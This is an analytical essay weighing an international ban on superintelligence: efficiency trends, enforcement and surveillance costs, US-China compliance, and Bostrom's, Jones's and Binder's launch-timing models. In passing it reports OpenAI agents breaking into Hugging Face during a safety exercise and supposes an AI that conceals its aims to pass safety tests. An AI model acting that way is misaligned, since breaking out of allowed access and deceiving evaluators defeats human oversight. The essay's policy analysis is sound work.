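Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10^25 operations today, and better training methods divide that number by the same factor each year. If the factor is three, training a model with the same ability in ten years would take 10^25/3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^20, operations. If the factor is six, it would take about 1.7 × 10^17. A single H100, at the speed assumed earlier for the Act's threshold, could complete the first training run in five days and the second in seven minutes.

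*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes its threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to a yearly rate of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is slightly above the range. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, cites an estimate that the operations needed for image recognition halved every nine months, also with wide uncertainty.

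Over ten years, the requirement falls about 380-fold at the slow end of Ho's interval and about 17-million-fold at the fast end. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

A ban would slow progress in training methods. Companies would have less reason to pay for better methods if they couldn't use them to build better models, and researchers couldn't test new ideas at full scale. Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), expected a six-month pause to slow such progress only "very slightly". Matthew Barnett thinks that small experiments and shared papers produce most of it, so a limit on large training runs would leave much of it unaffected. A ban lasting decades should have a larger effect than a six-month pause, but nobody has measured that effect. If a ban halved the pace,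 the requirement would still fall 243-fold in ten years, to about 4 × 10^22.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up. MIRI's draft already requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that threshold had to fall by two-thirds every year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years.

The calculation applies only to an ability that people already know how to produce. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, or whether the savings found so far would apply to it. There must also be some minimum below which no method works. That minimum may be low, since the human brain runs on about 12 watts. Matthew Barnett uses an estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that people will eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's limit for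 new training. Present methods need far more, but if he is right, even a limit on operations as strict as MIRI's would not be enough.

### Why some proposals restrict research

Because of this weakness, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, although its drafters call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry even more about sudden jumps than steady progress, because a jump might give inspectors no warning. They also fear that somebody will discover how to build AI with far less computing power than current methods need.

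They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs, which the treaty allows, use only approved methods, since a new technique would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Peter Barnett and colleagues go further and consider tracking where key researchers live and work, and monitoring their computers.

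A ban on research into new AI techniques might work for a while, since building a new technique into a frontier model currently takes a well-equipped team. Enforcing the ban would be much harder after twenty years. Universities would still teach the mathematics, and many researchers in other fields could move into AI. AI models might also do the forbidden research, so Peter Barnett and colleagues propose that developers instruct models not to help with it. In the United States, the First Amendment would make a ban on publishing such research hard to defend.

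However, a research ban could help even if some people evaded it. If it cut the number of researchers by nine-tenths and forced the rest to work in secret, without conferences or large experiments, progress would probably slow a great deal.

### Does a lasting ban need a police state?

Matthew Barnett thinks that keeping a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he says this is uncertain. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, more people will be able to build advanced AI. To stop them all, a government would have to watch what everyone does with a computer and suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. The surveillance would have to be worldwide, because any country that refused to join could become a base for AI development. He borrows Bostrom's example of a world where each citizen must wear a device that streams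 video and sound to the authorities.

He adds that the damage might outlast the ban. More than thirty years after reunification, East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, and he thinks habits formed under a surveillance state could persist in the same way.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate, doubted that a global ban would work, but put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if it did. She put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from a failure to align AI with human aims at only 1 or 2 percent. Her opposition makes sense given those estimates, but someone who shares Tegmark's estimate of a more than 90 percent chance of losing control could accept her estimate for tyranny and still want the ban. Matthew Barnett himself would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent.

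The monitoring that MIRI proposes would intrude on far fewer people than Bostrom's streaming device. Inspectors would visit chip factories and data centres, and hardly any household owns sixteen H100s. Most people would notice the ban only because their AI models stopped improving. AI researchers would lose much more, since officials could question them about their work and perhaps follow their movements without suspecting them of a crime. That is a real loss of liberty for tens of thousands of people, and a government could abuse these powers, but the rest of the population would not be watched in this way.

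A ban would be harder to enforce once ordinary computers are enough to build superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would take 10^27 operations by today's methods. That figure is only a guess, taken from the highest strict limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Suppose also that home computers become a threat once the requirement falls to 10^21 operations, which an H100 can perform in about a month and a good gaming computer in several months.

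| How fast the requirement falls | Years from 10^27 to 10^21 |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 8 |
| Threefold a year | 13 |
| Threefold every two years | 25 |
| 10 percent more efficient each year | 145 |

Under these assumptions, data-centre inspections would be enough for the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind only if training methods became no more than about 19 percent more efficient each year and home computers got no faster. Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continues, a household will be able to buy a million times as much computing power for the same money in 40 to 60 years, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. An eighty-year ban would therefore probably require limits on ordinary chips too, unless chip progress slows for other reasons or superintelligence takes far more than 10^27 operations.

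Matthew Barnett's argument is therefore weak for about the first decade of a ban and much stronger after that. MIRI's researchers largely agree with him about the later period. They write that unrestricted research would eventually make home computers dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They hope to avoid that situation by restricting a small group of researchers now.

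Alexander considers it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argues that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or don't keep them, and that voters who dislike AI will stop supporting a ban when it threatens their laptops and gaming computers. This fits most of the historical record. David Manheim, who argued for international regulation in the 2023 debate, pointed out that no arms treaty so far has led to global tyranny. But if governments would give up rather than search every home, a permanent ban would end when home computers become powerful enough to build advanced AI, whatever the statute says. Alexander thinks even drastic limits on computing would delay advanced AI by only a few decades.

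MIRI's researchers also argue that tyranny is more likely without a ban. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to someone who opposes a ban only because it concentrates power, but a weaker one to someone like Belrose, who could support laws that spread control of AI more widely without banning its development.

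### Chips that wait for the ban to end

Hardware would pile up during a halt, and Matthew Barnett warns that this "compute overhang" could make AI improve very suddenly afterwards. Alexander prefers gradual progress because it gives people a chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

Peter Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2024 and 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030. If hardware grew that much during a five-year halt, and training methods improved threefold a year (243-fold over five years), the first large training run after the halt could produce what would take about 24,000 times as much computing power today. The increase would probably be smaller, because companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. They would still want some, since running existing models for hundreds of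 millions of users takes a lot of hardware.

One of the plans that Peter Barnett and colleagues describe would stop the production of new AI chips instead. Rival governments could check this easily because the factories are few and large, and only the existing chips would be left when the halt ended. MIRI's draft is more permissive, letting companies keep their chips and use them for existing models. MIRI accepts that this shortens the "breakout time", meaning the warning that others would get if a country abandoned the treaty and started training. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. But people would lose AI services they already rely on, so far more of them would oppose the ban.

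Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by lifting the ban slowly, for example by raising the threshold tenfold every two years and testing the new models at each step. They would need to be firmly in control to do this, but Belrose expects pressure to build as countries outside the ban catch up, until the countries that imposed it have to lift it in a hurry.

If ordinary computers eventually made a ban unenforceable, a permanent ban would fare especially badly, because its drafters would have had no reason to plan for its end. It would collapse when the most people were able to build advanced AI. A moratorium can at least aim to end earlier, while data centres are still worth inspecting and officials can control what happens next. Someone who believes superintelligence will always be lethal can reply that a planned ending would be just as fatal, and would still prefer the longest possible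 delay.

### Would the United States and China comply?

MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The ban would therefore have to be worldwide, with the two governments helping to enforce it on everyone else.

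Matthew Barnett doubts that any international agreement to ban advanced AI would hold, because a country that broke it might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. He compares this with tax havens, which survive even though most governments want to get rid of them, because each haven profits from attracting other countries' money.

The comparison with tax havens works only for governments that reject premise 1, because a tax haven survives to enjoy its profits, while a country that built advanced AI would not if premise 1 is true. If both governments accept premise 1, each needs only good evidence that the other has stopped. If both think the risk is small, inspections would achieve nothing unless the penalties for building advanced AI outweighed the gains.

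Real governments may be somewhere in between. A president might believe that superintelligence is quite dangerous, suspect that China is building it secretly, and conclude that an American project would be less reckless. MIRI's drafters admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Better inspections would make this fear less common, but they can't remove it while hidden sites might exist.

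The United States and China have different reasons to hesitate. The United States would give up its lead. China would have more to fear if the agreement collapsed. Epoch attributes only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million chips to Chinese owners, so American companies could immediately start much larger training runs. China could reduce this disadvantage by making more of its own chips, but that would weaken the supply bottleneck on which inspections depend.

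So far the United States and China have agreed on much less than a ban. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue announced in September to cover ways of testing models before release. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would not limit the size of the models either country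 trains.

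## Models that count the people now alive

If superintelligence were banned, everyone now alive would still eventually die of something else. Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models around this fact in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that went well to cure diseases and reverse ageing. People could therefore die either from developing superintelligence or from waiting too long to make it safer.

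Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. He measures how long they can expect to live and how good their lives will be.

### Forty years or 1,400

In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

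(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below about 97 percent.

This compares launching with never launching, so it tests a permanent ban. The ban does worse even at a 90 percent risk of extinction, where launching would give people 140 expected years of life instead of 40. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the arithmetic and still refuse to launch, since they think death is close to certain with present methods.

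The general formula uses hazards, meaning yearly chances of dying. Let m₀ be the hazard without superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

When the hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. With equal quality of life, the limit is again 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to life expectancy, m₁ would be 1/60 and the limit would fall to one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be two thirds. So the 97 percent comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish death from old age.

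### When waiting makes AI safer

A government can also postpone the launch. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the chance of failure by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. If s is the continuous rate of improvement (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10 percent a year), waiting is worthwhile until the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

At 10 percent a year, this is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes a little over nine years to fall that far. The table gives the best delay for other cases, from the same formula.

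| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly. If research reduces it very slowly, a long wait is pointless unless the risk is very high. For example, if a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, it will still be 45 percent after ten years, and 22 percent of the people now alive will have died. The eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would leave about one in seven alive, so a view that counts only present people will hardly ever support waiting that long.

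### Years that count for less

In these results, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom's medium case discounts later years by 3 percent a year. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have.

Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. To model this, he raises the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics.

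The next table compares launching now with never launching as these assumptions are added. The limits follow from Bostrom's formulas, although he does not list them.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life after the launch twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with extra years counting for less | 61% |

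All four limits are far above any risk a regulator would normally tolerate, but a modest discount rate alone lowers the limit by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, expects no progress on safety and discounts at 3 percent should prefer a permanent ban, unless life after the launch would also be much better than life today.

Waiting can be better than launching immediately even if the future would be extremely good, because waiting can raise the chance of reaching it. If safety improves by 10 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life afterwards would be.

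### Building quickly and pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it in their research. He models weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios it is also best to speed up development.

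Like Ball's objection, this counts against a ban on training, which would stop the work before the most productive research could begin. But Bostrom's model assumes that all the danger comes at launch and that developers can safely study a finished system until then. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, and there is some evidence against it: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If building the system is as dangerous as launching it, a pause after it is built would come too late to prevent the danger of building it.

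Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Developers start out thinking a system is equally likely to have any of seven levels of risk, which range from 1 to 99 percent and average 50 percent. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its actual risk. By Bayes' rule, a single pass before any further safety work would lower their average estimate of the risk to about 20 percent. The best policy is then to launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures, and most of the expected delays are short.

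The tests are useful in the model because dangerous systems usually fail them. A system that concealed its aims could pass every time, so passing would give no information about whether it was safe. Anyone who accepts premise 2, that no available test can show a system to be safe, should therefore ignore this part of the model.

### When the best choice is never to launch

Under Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent ban is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it. Even if the risk started at 99 percent and fell by just 0.1 percent a year, his basic timing formula would give a wait of about 58 years, after which launching the AI would give people now alive slightly more expected life than a permanent ban.

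Better medicine could greatly reduce the number of people who die during a long moratorium. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might then be sensible. If deaths from all causes fell by 90 percent after five years, as many people would die during the wait as die in 9.5 years at today's rate. Supporters of a ban therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing.

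Bostrom does not estimate how likely an effective treatment for ageing is. A reader complained about this in the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because such a treatment would change the best date far more than most of the factors he models. In reply to a related comment, Bostrom said that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also accepted that better cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for later revival, would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it.

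### The chance that nobody lifts the ban

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. Officials might write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI from companies into the military. A campaign for a pause might turn some supporters violent, or push AI companies to unite against outside pressure and sideline their own safety researchers. He also worries about secret projects, stockpiled computing power and a gradual move towards totalitarian enforcement.

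The main danger of a moratorium is that it becomes a "de facto permaban" without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Bostrom suggests two ways this could happen. People may put off a frightening step each time it arrives, like a swimmer who keeps waiting another minute before getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough that waiting a few more decades suits them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group has taken over with its own reasons to wait.

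He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in most cases. A leading company that pauses alone must resume work once a rival catches up. A national moratorium is harder to end, particularly if it grew out of a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. The risk of endless delay is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because nobody could continue the work.

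Bostrom does not put a number on this risk. The following example uses his assumptions but is not in his paper. Suppose a 20-year ban reduces the chance of failure to 5 percent. Governments then either lift the ban and launch, with probability r, or keep it forever. The risk of death until launch is 1/40 a year.

1. During the ban, people live an average of 40 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 15.7 more years.
2. About 61 percent of them, or e^(−0.5), are still alive when it is due to end.
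3. Each survivor can expect 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 more years if governments lift the ban, and 40 if they don't.
4. The total is 15.7 + 0.607 × [1,330r + 40(1 − r)], or about 40 + 782r years.

Launching now at a 50 percent risk gives 700 years, so the ban is better only if r, the chance that governments lift it on time, is above about 84 percent. At a 90 percent risk, launching now gives 140 years, and the ban is better if r is above about 13 percent. If the risk today is below about 41 percent, launching now is better even if governments are certain to lift the ban on time.

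Lifting the ban late also reduces its value. If each Congress after the 20 years has a one-in-eight chance of repealing it, as in the earlier example, the extra wait averages 16 years. Many people die during that wait, so the ban is worth as much as one with an r of about 71 percent, which isn't enough at a 50 percent risk. Someone who counts only present people should therefore care a great deal about the exit condition.

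The 84 percent figure depends heavily on treating all 1,400 years as equally valuable. With a 3 percent discount rate, launching now at a 50 percent risk is worse than a permanent ban, so even an r of zero would be enough. If life after the launch is also twice as good, r has to exceed about 99 percent. Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers in his models and says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

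### Priority to the worst-off

Many people think society should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching advanced AI sooner, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The old and sick are also the least able to wait.

Under his timing formula, the best launch date is later for younger people than for older people. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a person who expects to live eight more years does best with an immediate launch, while a person who expects to live 60 more years does best if the launch is nearly 13 years away. Giving more weight to the first person brings the date forward.

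Bostrom says that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years left to live than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, but people there also die earlier, so their youth doesn't mean that they can wait longer.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that the misfortune is dying before then. On that view the young deserve priority, and because a failed launch mainly threatens them, the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem to matter less in old age mainly when they bring illness, loneliness and dependence, which a successful superintelligence should relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent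 health.

That is a good reply to the idea of a full life, but the argument also needs the benefits to reach the worst-off. One commenter doubted that everyone would get a longer life. Another feared that powerful people would align AI with their own wishes and use it to dominate everyone else forever. If only the rich received the treatments, the poor would bear the risk of extinction but gain little, so giving priority to the worst-off would favour delay. Poor children, who are also among the worst-off, would lose decades of life if the launch failed.

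### Growth, income and longer lives

Economists have studied a similar trade-off with income as the main benefit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States historically, but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by this ratio, is less than the growth rate. The ratio rises as people become richer and have more to lose, so eventually they should switch the AI off.

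If the yearly risk is 1 percent, they should stop when the multiple reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption that each doubling of consumption is worth the same, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should stop at a multiple of five. The multiple is already six, so they should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

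Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If the coefficient is 2 and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, people should use the AI for only 4.5 years, which makes them 57 percent richer and carries a 4 percent total chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years.

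Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI, as in Bostrom's model. The AI can also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long |
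|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, the good that consumption can do for anyone has a limit, and people in a rich country are already fairly close to it. Even unlimited wealth then justifies only a small gamble. A longer life justifies a much larger one, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life.

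Under Jones's baseline discounting, halving the death rate justifies a 25 percent risk even if nobody gets any richer, so most of the acceptable risk in the bottom two rows comes from medicine. Aguirre and Tegmark think that weaker AI could deliver most of the medical benefits. If they are right, superintelligence would mainly add wealth, and the acceptable risk would drop back to a few percent. That seems to me the best argument for a ban for someone who cares only about present people, though it depends on how much weaker AI can do against ageing.

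Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower all his limits. He also leaves out spending on safety, which he took up later in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases, which suggests that small changes can reverse these models' recommendations.

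### Objections to counting only present people

The mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom strongly influenced his views on AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped found the movement that cares about the far future. He calls Bostrom's statement of this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can tell critics of the conclusions that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers read the paper as a reason to hurry. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

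Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online comments. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth working out. That is a fair defence of the research, and both the title and the abstract state the restriction. However, the abstract opens by presenting the comparison with surgery as fact, and readers are likely to remember that sentence without the restriction.

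Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This argument works for living people's concern for one another, but it does not cover the wish many of them have for humanity to continue. Even a person-affecting view could count that wish, because the people who hold it already exist, and counting it would favour waiting.

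One of Bostrom's footnotes says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter concluded that killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life would then score the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find the first deal monstrous. The commenter argued that the second is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors of the first could have children.

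Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal lives. These differences are real, but they are also reasons to doubt that expected years of life can settle the question, and the later models still use a version of that measure.

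The commenter pointed out that the best date under the timing model can also carry a high risk. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting until the risk was 5 percent would take 45 years, and only about a third of the people now alive would live to benefit.

Other commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. One said Bostrom could have made an immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases by choosing a billion years instead. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said the objection fails for his fuller models. It mostly fails for the basic timing model too. When safety improves by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the risk at which launching becomes best only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. But if success added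 just 20 years of life, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, which takes almost 20 years from a starting risk of 50 percent.

The models also give a failed launch a value of zero, which assumes that nothing worse than death could happen. One commenter thought permanent servitude was a more likely result of AI that almost works. Including outcomes worse than death would favour a longer wait or a ban. But Bostrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

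Another objection was that the launch might never come. If the average living person always has 40 years left, a government that reran the model every year might find each time that it should wait three more years. That would not happen in the timing model as long as safety kept improving, because the risk threshold for launching stays fixed while the actual risk falls towards it. A more realistic cause of endless delay is officials who always have personal reasons to wait, as in Bostrom's own example.

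One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. He supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, this assumption extends the wait from about nine years to 22 and cuts the remaining chance of extinction from 32 to 16 percent.

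## Models and arguments that count future generations

The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live. On this view, an eighty-year ban is very different from a permanent one, because eighty years is a tiny part of the time humanity may have left. For someone who counts only people now alive, an eighty-year ban is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because most of those people will die while it lasts.

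### What a percentage point of risk is worth

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that

1. it contains about 10^13 stars;
2. each star could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second;
3. simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second.

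The supercluster could then support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. People who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his lower estimate, in which 10 billion biological humans live around each star. Delay then prevents more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though they seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years and governments can delay a technology by decades at most, so a delay would use up little of the time available for settling space. Extinction would prevent settlement entirely. He says that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

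He doesn't set out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose humanity could flourish for T years, all equally valuable, and has a chance p of surviving to do so. Going ahead now is worth pT. Waiting d years to raise the chance to p + Δ is worth (p + Δ)(T − d), which is more if

d < TΔ/(p + Δ).

If T is a billion years and the extra percentage point raises p from 99 to 100 percent, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If it raises p from 50 to 51 percent, the limit is nearly 20 million years. The eighty-year delay that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would be worthwhile if it added one in 25 million to a 50 percent chance of survival.

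On this view, almost any moratorium that makes superintelligence safer is justified, as long as waiting is harmless and the moratorium ends. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he originally used it for the loss from delay.

### Why this does not justify a permanent ban

If the delay d lasts for all T years, the value of waiting is zero no matter how much safer superintelligence becomes. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a very long moratorium but not a permanent ban. His definition of existential risk covers anything that would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 paper he listed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as one kind of existential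 catastrophe. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A ban that nobody ever lifted could meet these definitions even if humanity lived comfortably for millions of years.

Whether a permanent ban is better than launching superintelligence now depends on how much humanity can achieve without it. Let f be the fraction of its potential that humanity keeps under a permanent ban, and x the risk of extinction from launching now. Leaving other dangers aside, the ban is better if f is greater than 1 − x. The ban therefore has to preserve more than 90 percent of humanity's potential if the risk is 10 percent, but only more than 10 percent if the risk is 90 percent.

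If people stayed on Earth, f would be tiny by Bostrom's way of counting. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to 5 × 10^16 lives over 500 million years. In his scenario of a settled supercluster, a population of only biological humans would pass that total in under half an hour.

But people might reach other stars without superintelligence. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, a small fraction of a billion years. Engineers would have millions of years to design it, with help from weaker AI. The Milky Way has only a few percent of the supercluster's stars, though, and crossing the supercluster at that speed would take about 11 billion years. If simulated people count as much as biological ones, and only superintelligence could create them, f falls by a further factor of 10^15.

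All these fractions assume that a thousand times as many good lives is a thousand times as valuable. Someone who thinks that 500 million good years on Earth would achieve most of what matters could put f close to 1 and accept a permanent ban even when the risk is modest. Bostrom allows that some of what is good, such as diversity, may not grow with population, but he thinks his conclusion holds as long as a significant part does.

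People who believe that superintelligence would be lethal however it was built can ignore f. In their view, the extra potential was never available, so humanity would give up nothing by banning superintelligence permanently.

### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom's calculation leaves out the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation before anyone builds superintelligence. His 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view for future work, but it summarises a 2021 model by Binder that includes this background hazard, the yearly chance that civilisation ends for reasons other than advanced AI.

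Suppose the background hazard is δ a year, and a launch at time t succeeds with probability p(t). Success ends all further danger, and failure means extinction. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−δt), so its overall chance of a good future is

W(t) = e^(−δt) × p(t).

Waiting a little longer changes this chance at the rate

W′(t) = e^(−δt) × [p′(t) − δp(t)].

Waiting helps as long as p′/p is greater than δ, because the bracket is then positive. The best time to launch is when p′/p equals δ, which means the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the yearly background hazard.

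Now suppose safety research cuts the risk of a failed launch at a continuous rate s. The rule then says to launch when the risk has fallen to

δ/(δ + s).

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year (s ≈ 0.105), the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes 38 years. Waiting gives humanity a 95 percent chance of a good future, compared with 50 percent if it launches immediately. In Bostrom's basic model for people now alive, the same starting risk and rate of progress gave a wait of nine years and a launch at a risk of 19 percent. The wait is shorter because individuals die at a much higher rate than civilisations.

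| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk is | Wait, if risk falls 10% a year | Launch when the risk is | Wait, if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 1% | 391 years |
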